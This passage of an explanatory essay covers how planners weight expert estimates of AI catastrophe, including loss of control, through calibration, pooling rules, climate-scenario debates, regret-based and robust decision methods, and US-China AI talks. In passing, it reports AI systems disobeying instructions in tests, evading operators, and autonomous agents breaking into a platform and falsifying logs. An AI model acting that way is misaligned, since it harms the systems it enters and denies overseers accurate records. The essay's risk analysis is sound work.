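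Performance weights did less well on a panel spread around the world. For its study of foodborne disease, the World Health Organization questioned experts remotely and in five languages. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, report that only four of the 72 experts (6%) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. The experts worked in 112 overlapping panels, and performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of them, compared with 97% in other studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the weaker results to compromises required by the study's size, such as the lack of face-to-face interviews. A comparison of national groups on AI would probably need many of the same compromises.

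### Test questions for disasters that haven't happened

*Expert Elicitation*, an article about the classical model, points out that analysts use expert judgement when they lack data, which is also when they will struggle to check it. Test questions are meant to get around this by coming from the same field as the real ones. Hanea and Nane rank test questions by subject and timing. The best ones concern the same subject as the real questions and ask about something that will soon be known, while questions about the past of a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

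No one can write ideal calibration questions for AI catastrophes. Analysts could ask how often next year's AI systems will disobey an instruction in a planned safety test, how much companies will lose to AI-assisted fraud, or how long the power was out after past cyberattacks. These are reasonable questions about related subjects, but a system disobeying in a test is very different from a million deaths. Experts' skill at one kind of judgment also seems to transfer poorly to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities go together.

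Experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament were about equally accurate on short-run questions. Weights based on those questions would therefore have been about equal too, and would not have helped settle the eightfold disagreement about extinction.

Another problem is that the planner wants the probability of an event, but in almost every application of the classical model, experts give percentiles for quantities. Hanea and Nane mention a version for probabilities, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more test questions because each result says little about an expert's accuracy when the events are unlikely. For example, if ten unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens. An expert who wrongly assigned each one 10% would have given that outcome a 35% chance, so it is only weak evidence against her.

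Test questions could also favour one country's experts. Americans will find the questions easier if most of them concern American data centres and court cases. The classical model limits this advantage, because an expert who doesn't know a number can give a wide range and still be well calibrated. The wide range lowers only her information score, and a factor of two is already a noticeable difference between information scores. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, so unfamiliar facts will lower her weight less than anything that makes her misjudge how wide her ranges should be, such as a poor translation, too little practice with percentiles, or an interview over a bad connection.

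*Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of three African countries, suggests how pooled weights could favour one country's experts because of their training. The panels in all three countries got the same ten test questions, none of them about the countries under study, which seems fair. Every expert scored below 0.05 because their ranges were too narrow, although the combined answers were well calibrated. Many experts in an earlier American study had done well individually, but that study was held in person. Pooling the two sets of experts and weighting them by record would have given most of the weight to the Americans, perhaps only because their training sessions were better.

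A planner can reduce the problem by training all groups in the same way and balancing the questions across countries. She can then calculate the weights twice, once from the questions about group A's countries and once from those about group B's. If the weights change a lot, they reflect local knowledge or luck more than general skill. She should also count how many experts from each country are above the cut-off. In the ice-sheet study, only two Europeans and six Americans had much influence. On an AI panel with similarly few influential experts, one country's experts might all get no weight.

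### How many experts count as few

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) summarises decades of work by the statisticians Robert Winkler and Robert Clemen on experts who share backgrounds, methods or data. Such experts largely repeat each other, however reliable each one is, so an analyst has to assess the overlap between their opinions separately from each expert's reliability.

At one extreme, each expert's information is entirely private. Dietrich and List imagine a climate panel whose members all start with a probability much lower than 90% and reach 90% from different evidence. The panel's answer should then be above 90%, because together its members know more than any one of them. They therefore recommend multiplying the probabilities. The logarithmic rule does this only after raising each probability to a fractional power, and the average doesn't multiply them at all. Multiplication also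 requires knowing what probabilities the experts held before they saw their evidence. If groups A and B began by considering the three cases equally likely, multiplication puts loss of control at 0.4%. If they began at 5%, 25% and 70%, it gives 4.2%. At the other extreme, the experts share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it, and Dietrich and List favour logarithmic pooling.

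AI experts are somewhere in between. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows what this means for averages. Part of an average's error shrinks as more experts join, but the part caused by correlation, the tendency of experts to be wrong in the same direction, doesn't. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* experts are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

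independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, group A's 79 experts are worth 3.2 independent experts and group B's 21 are worth 3.0. Inviting a thousand more people to join A would raise its figure only to 3.3.

This gives the planner a reason for nearly equal weights that has nothing to do with fairness. But it depends on how much the groups share with each other. If we assume that all the experts are equally reliable and that neither group leans one way overall, the weights that make the linear result most accurate are:

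| Correlation between experts from different groups | Best weight for group A | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 6.2% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 6.4% |
| 0.3 (the same as within groups) | 79% | 8.3% |

In the last row, experts share as much with foreign colleagues as with those in their own country, so the best policy is to ignore nationality and count every expert once. People who disagree about whether to weight by expert or by country may therefore be disagreeing about whether researchers in different countries learn from the same sources.

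The answer may vary between parts of a scenario, since the groups probably share more of what they know about AI systems than of what they know about regulators and power grids. The planner could count by expert when she pools the chance that advanced AI arrives, count by group when she pools the chance of a disaster given that it arrives, and multiply the two results. She can't safely weight each of the three cases separately, because the pooled probabilities may not add up to 1. If A gets 79% of the weight on loss of control, B gets 79% on misuse, and they share the weight equally on "neither", the total is 1.05.

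Nobody knows the true correlations for AI disasters. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of resolved cases needed to learn the best way of combining experts grows exponentially with the number of experts if there are no limits on how their information overlaps. The planner has no resolved cases, but she can ask each expert which papers, tests and colleagues most influenced their answer, and give experts with nearly the same list little more combined weight than one expert.

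Combining well-calibrated experts does not always help. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best calibration score, but all three combined scored worse than any one of them alone. Two of the three had given correlated answers, and removing one of those two restored the score. The study used 13 test questions, so this could be luck, and Hanea and Nane call for more research on it.

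### When to keep the groups apart

The four pooled figures for loss of control in the example run from 4.6% to 8.3%, and each comes from a defensible rule and set of weights. A planner who publishes only one of them hides both that spread and the wider one between the groups. A figure near 6% is a compromise between people who say 2% and people who say 10%, and nobody on the panel believes the risk is close to 6%.

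Pooling is reasonable when the groups answered the same question, their answers are fairly close, and either answer would lead to much the same plan. Groups A and B could pool their estimates of the chance of any catastrophe, 30% and 32%, without losing much information. They disagree much more about how that chance divides between loss of control and misuse, so the planner should report both groups' answers beside the pooled one for each of those risks. If the groups understood the question differently, she shouldn't pool their answers at all, because no choice of weights can correct for that difference.

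She could also report a range. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject for philosophers, covers methods that combine experts' judgments into a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the example, the range would be 2% to 10% for loss of control and 20% to 30% for misuse. She then wouldn't have to choose between weights of 79% and 50%. But one extreme answer can widen a range greatly, so she should also report how many experts are near each end.

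A planner should also test her plan against each group's complete set of answers, rather than combining the highest figures from the two ranges. Those figures, 10% and 30%, would leave only 60% for "neither". Group A gave "neither" 70% and group B gave it 68%, so the combined worst case would be more pessimistic than either group's answers.

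## Using the weights in planning

The planner has four defensible numbers for loss of control, ranging from 4.6% to 8.3%. Before using them, she might ask whether scenarios should have probabilities at all, a question climate researchers have argued about since 2001.

### The dispute in climate research

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The developers refused to say how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year, and two of the developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied there. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarises the arguments on both sides.

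Schneider argues that policymakers need probabilities to decide how to respond to a risk. If experts don't supply them, the people who use the scenarios will supply their own, and he argues that the experts' numbers, though subjective, will be better. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports that he later said telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how likely that is.

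The second premise soon proved right. Climate scientists who needed probabilities for a temperature forecast assumed that all the scenarios were equally likely. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report by the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that many other users counted scenarios or spread the probability evenly over the whole range. An AI planner who splits her budget evenly across scenarios does much the same. The third premise also has some support in AI. Experts beat the public on the persuasion tournament's short-run questions, but nobody has checked their long-run forecasts.

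Grübler and Nakicenovic replied that emissions depend on social choices, and that social systems are fundamentally different from the systems natural scientists study. They argued that probabilities therefore make sense for the climate's response to carbon dioxide but not for how much people will choose to emit. They also thought that assigning probabilities without the knowledge to support them would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

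The chance of losing control of AI clearly depends on what companies build and what governments allow, but a planner can be uncertain about other people's choices in the same way as about the weather. A hospital manager preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks has no influence over AI law, so she can treat a new law as an event that may or may not happen. The worry about spurious precision is harder to answer. A planner can give a wide range instead of a single number, but a range of 0.1% to 50% won't help her much.

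Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, concluded that the question was unresolved and that the answer depends heavily on context. According to *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019), scenarios without probabilities are hard to use in risk assessment. The opposing view appears in the title of a letter to *Nature*, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020).

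The most useful answer may be in *Global-Change Scenarios*, which finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario is mainly a projection of one quantity, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and weakest when it is a rich story about society. It also argues that probabilities become more valuable as users become more numerous and varied, because the developers can't explain to each user what they had in mind. AI scenarios usually start as rich stories, but the short version our planner wrote for her experts describes one precise event, so it is much closer to a projection of one quantity.

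### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can become wrong because people act on it. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 10% without strong safeguards and 2% with them, and the government will require safeguards only if experts put the chance above 5%. Any number the experts publish will then be wrong. If they publish a number above 5%, the government acts and the chance falls to 2%. If they publish 5% or less, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 10%.

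This version of the problem depends on the government having a sharp cut-off. Suppose instead that the chance of safeguards rises steadily with the published figure, from zero at 0% to certainty at 10%. If the experts publish *p* (in per cent), the chance of safeguards is *p*/10, and the true chance of losing control is

10 − 8 × *p*/10.

This equals *p* when *p* is about 5.6. If the experts publish 5.6%, there is a 56% chance that the government will require safeguards, and the forecast will be right. But to find that number, the experts have to know how the government responds to forecasts, which may be harder to predict than the technology. Dessai and Hulme consider this sort of behaviour largely unpredictable.

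The experts can avoid this problem by publishing the two conditional figures, 10% and 2%, which stay correct whatever the government does. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is therefore much stronger against unconditional forecasts than against conditional ones. van Vuuren and colleagues use a similar compromise for emissions. They argue that it's hard to give a meaningful probability for economic growth over a century, but easier if we first assume rapid globalisation. They ran their energy model 750 times with inputs chosen to fit each storyline, but didn't assign probabilities to the storylines.

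The figure a planner needs depends on how much power she has. The hospital manager can use an unconditional figure, but the American government can't, because its own decisions are part of the forecast. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes this problem in climate planning. If scenario developers leave out the highest emissions because they expect strict climate policy, officials may see only mild scenarios and decide that strict policy is unnecessary, even though the scenarios assumed it. Similarly, an official who reads "2%" for an AI risk without knowing that the experts had assumed strong safeguards could decide that those safeguards are unnecessary.

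### Experts who weighted emission scenarios

Ho and colleagues tested whether climate experts could weight emissions in practice. They divided the range of possible emissions in 2100 into six intervals and showed each expert all 15 pairs of intervals. For each pair, the expert moved a slider to show how much more likely one interval was than the other. The researchers then calculated the probabilities that best fitted the answers.

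A planner could do the same with the three cases from the pooling example. Suppose an expert says that misuse is three times as likely as loss of control, and that "neither" is four times as likely as misuse. "Neither" should then be 12 times as likely as loss of control, which gives probabilities of 6.25% for loss of control, 18.75% for misuse and 75% for neither. If she instead says 10 times, her answers are slightly inconsistent. The analyst can take the geometric mean of each case's ratios and rescale, which gives about 6.9%, 19.5% and 73.5%. Experts don't have to make their answers add up to 100%, and the analyst can see how consistent the answers are. In their first study, Ho and colleagues dropped six of the 44 participants because their answers were unusually inconsistent.

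The 66 experts whose answers were kept across three studies clearly did not consider all levels of emissions equally likely. Under current policies, only three gave a median within the range of the highest-emissions pathway and none gave one above it, though an expert with a lower median could still give that range some probability. Weighting the five standard pathways equally would give that pathway 20%. The experts also responded sensibly to a change of policy. Of the 28 who judged emissions both under current policies and under the Paris Agreement, 23 gave a lower median under the agreement.

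This supports Schneider's view that experts can say something about the weights, but it doesn't show that the experts are right. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 was 58 billion tonnes a year, compared with 87 billion from six computer models. Ho and colleagues suggest that the experts may share assumptions, or that the models may ignore links between population and economic growth. Some experts refused to take part because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios, so the results leave out the people who agreed most with Grübler and Nakicenovic.

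### When the disagreement matters

Suppose a safeguard costs $7 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, but only if loss of control happens. It is worth buying if the chance of that scenario is above 7%. The planner can compare this threshold with the groups' own estimates and the four pooled weights:

| Source of the weight | Loss of control | Expected gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 0.100 | $3.0 million |
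| Linear pooling, 79% for A | 0.083 | $1.3 million |
| Logarithmic pooling, 79% for A | 0.072 | $0.2 million |
| Linear pooling, 50% for A | 0.060 | −$1.0 million |
| Logarithmic pooling, 50% for A | 0.046 | −$2.4 million |
| Group B alone | 0.020 | −$5.0 million |

She should buy the safeguard if she counts every expert once, but not if she gives the two groups equal weight. The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling doesn't affect the decision. The third row is so close to the threshold that a mistake there would matter very little.

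If the safeguard cost $3 million, the threshold would be 3%. All four pooled weights are above that, so the planner could buy it without deciding how to combine the groups' estimates. Group B's own estimate would still be too low to justify buying it. The groups would agree only if the safeguard cost less than $2 million, when both would buy it, or more than $10 million, when neither would.

Planners would therefore do well to calculate the threshold before spending months improving the panel. Each safeguard has its own threshold, so a general reference level, such as the 10% chance of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues used, can't replace it. The threshold also depends on how well the safeguard works. If the safeguard averted only half the loss, the planner would need a probability above 14%, and neither group would buy it. Experts who disagree about loss of control may disagree just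 as much about how well the safeguard works.

### Showing each group's result

The simplest alternative to one set of weights is to give decision-makers the first and last rows of the table. They can see that the safeguard gains $3 million if group A is right and loses $5 million if group B is right, and they can ask each group for its reasons.

This works well when there are many measures to choose from. The planner can sort them into those that both groups would fund, those that neither would, and those that only one would, so officials need to debate only the last set. They may also find measures that help in more than one scenario. If the $7 million safeguard also averted $10 million of the loss from misuse, its expected benefit would be $12 million using group A's numbers and $5 million using group B's. The groups would still disagree, but the lowest of the four pooled weights would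 give a benefit of about $7.1 million, just enough to justify the purchase.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions without probabilities. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available in the scenario that happens. The planner works out the largest regret that each choice could cause and picks the choice for which it is smallest. For the original safeguard, the regrets in millions of dollars are:

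| Choice | Loss of control | Misuse | Neither | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Don't buy | 93 | 0 | 0 | 93 |

She should therefore buy. Nobody had to estimate the chance of anything, so groups A and B have nothing to argue about.

This rule ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely disaster can dominate the plan. Even if the chance of losing control were one in a billion, she would still buy the safeguard at any price below $50 million, because the price would be less than the regret of going without it.

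The answer also depends on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose we add one where the safeguard malfunctions and causes a $100 million crash that would not otherwise have happened. The regret of buying is now $107 million, more than the $93 million regret of not buying, so she shouldn't buy. To decide whether to include the malfunction, she would have to judge how probable it is.

Even an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose there are two measures, P and Q, and the losses that remain after paying for each are:

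| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| P | $20 million | $50 million |
| Q | $60 million | $0 |

The largest regret is $50 million for P and $40 million for Q, so the planner picks Q. Then somebody proposes a third measure, R, which would leave no losses in the loss-of-control scenario but $100 million in the misuse scenario. R has the largest regret of the three, so she won't pick it. But because R does so well in the loss-of-control scenario, adding it raises Q's largest regret to $60 million, while P's stays at $50 million. She therefore has to switch from Q to P, even though she has rejected R.

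She could keep the probabilities and apply the rule to the two groups instead of the scenarios. Her expected regret is $5 million if she buys the original safeguard and group B is right, and $3 million if she doesn't buy it and group A is right. She therefore shouldn't buy it, the opposite of the earlier answer. With two groups and a choice between buying and not buying, this method always gives the same decision as a plain average of the groups' probabilities, so it gives each group a weight of 50% even though she never explicitly chose weights.

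### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the conditions under which it would fail. It is one of the methods that Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recommend under "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely different inputs are, or how to value the results. (This is the same Nakicenovic who had argued with Schneider.)

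Analysts use a computer to generate a large number of plausible futures and test each plan in all of them. They look for robust plans, which do reasonably well in almost all of the futures, then find what the bad cases have in common and try to add cheap protection against them. They consider probabilities last. In an example from climate policy, Lempert and colleagues show how likely severe damage and high climate variability would have to be before a decision-maker should abandon the robust plan for another. Experts don't have to agree on those probabilities, as long as their estimates all favour the same plan.

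Our planner could look for a more flexible plan in the same way. Suppose she can pay $2 million now to prepare the safeguard and another $6 million to finish it if there is a warning, such as an AI system evading its operators in a test. A warning comes in 80% of the cases that would lead to loss of control and in 10% of the others, and always leaves enough time. The expected gains compared with doing nothing are:

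| Plan | If group A is right | If group B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | $3.0 million | −$5.0 million |
| Prepare now, finish after a warning | $5.0 million | −$1.1 million |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

Preparing now is the best of the three plans if the chance of losing control is between about 3.4% and 18%. All four pooled weights are in that range, so she no longer has to choose between the weights. Group B would still prefer to do nothing, but by its own numbers the compromise costs only $1.1 million.

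The result depends on how often warnings come. If they came in only 30% of the cases that lead to loss of control, preparing and waiting would never be the best plan, and the threshold would again be 7%. The planner now has to estimate how likely a warning is before a disaster, rather than how likely the disaster is. That may be easier to study, since researchers can at least check how often tests detect problems that they have planted in AI systems.

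Lempert and colleagues admit their approach is also subjective. Analysts choose the models, the range of each input and the plans to compare, and a critic should always ask what they left out. Lempert and colleagues say the usual approach of starting from probabilities is probably more useful when science can define the problem well or when there are few opportunities to protect against several dangers at once. A planner with a tight budget may have few such opportunities.

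### What governments and institutes do

Much of the published work on AI scenarios does not give weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, describes expert disagreement about loss of control. A planner can learn from it that the uncertainty is real, but she still has to choose a weight herself.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. It builds them from two questions: whether AI research by AI systems speeds up progress, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. CFG chose the scenarios partly because they were plausible and partly because they were varied and thought-provoking. Policymakers are supposed to test their plans against all of them, as in a small version of robust decision making. Each scenario lists its assumptions,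 which makes it easier to check.

In "Plateau", for example, AI systems still struggle with long tasks, and progress has flattened by late 2026. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. A planner who had given each scenario 20% should probably then have lowered her weight for "Plateau". Without weights, she could only have kept the scenario or dropped it.

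An extreme scenario without a probability can also mislead the public. In 2002 a Pentagon office commissioned a worst-case scenario about abrupt climate change, with sudden cooling, food shortages and 400 million migrants by 2020. Its authors acknowledged that it stretched the limits of plausibility. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that when the scenario came out in 2004, the *Observer* used it to attack American climate policy, and other newspapers suggested that the government had suppressed it. A vivid scenario about AI could easily mislead the public in a similar way.

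Sarma and colleagues, who advise preparing for scenarios without first settling their probabilities, also want governments to set explicit triggers for changing course. The two they suggest are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. These would work like the warning in the planner's third plan. But Sarma and colleagues also note that some credible forecasters expect human-level AI within one to four years, which could be too soon for much of the preparation to be finished. Before relying on a trigger, a planner should check that it would leave her enough time to act before the disaster.

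National risk registers come closer to weights, because they often score each risk by likelihood and impact. Britain's 2023 register did this for dozens of emergencies, but it put AI in a separate group of long-term "chronic" risks, which it did not score. Even if AI had a score, the likelihood bands might be too wide to help. One band runs from 5% to 25%, so it would include both a disaster with a 6% chance and one with a 20% chance, but the $7 million safeguard would be worth buying only for the second.

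### The dialogue between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, notes that the White House had not said which incidents would count or what each side would share.

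Some of the proposed topics are close to the planner's scenarios. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he also said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. The next step was to be a meeting in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

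Neither government has announced a shared risk assessment, in which experts from both countries would estimate how likely and how harmful the same scenarios are. Exchanging test methods is a more modest aim, but it could help with a shared assessment later by giving experts in both countries more similar evidence.

The incident channel will require some agreement about severity. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks. This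 is close to the planner's split between unintended and intended disasters.

A common threshold would also help with the shortage of questions for testing experts. If both governments counted incidents in the same way and published the totals, researchers could ask American and Chinese experts to predict next year's total and see whose predictions were accurate. But the governments may prefer to keep the totals secret, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well they protect sensitive information.
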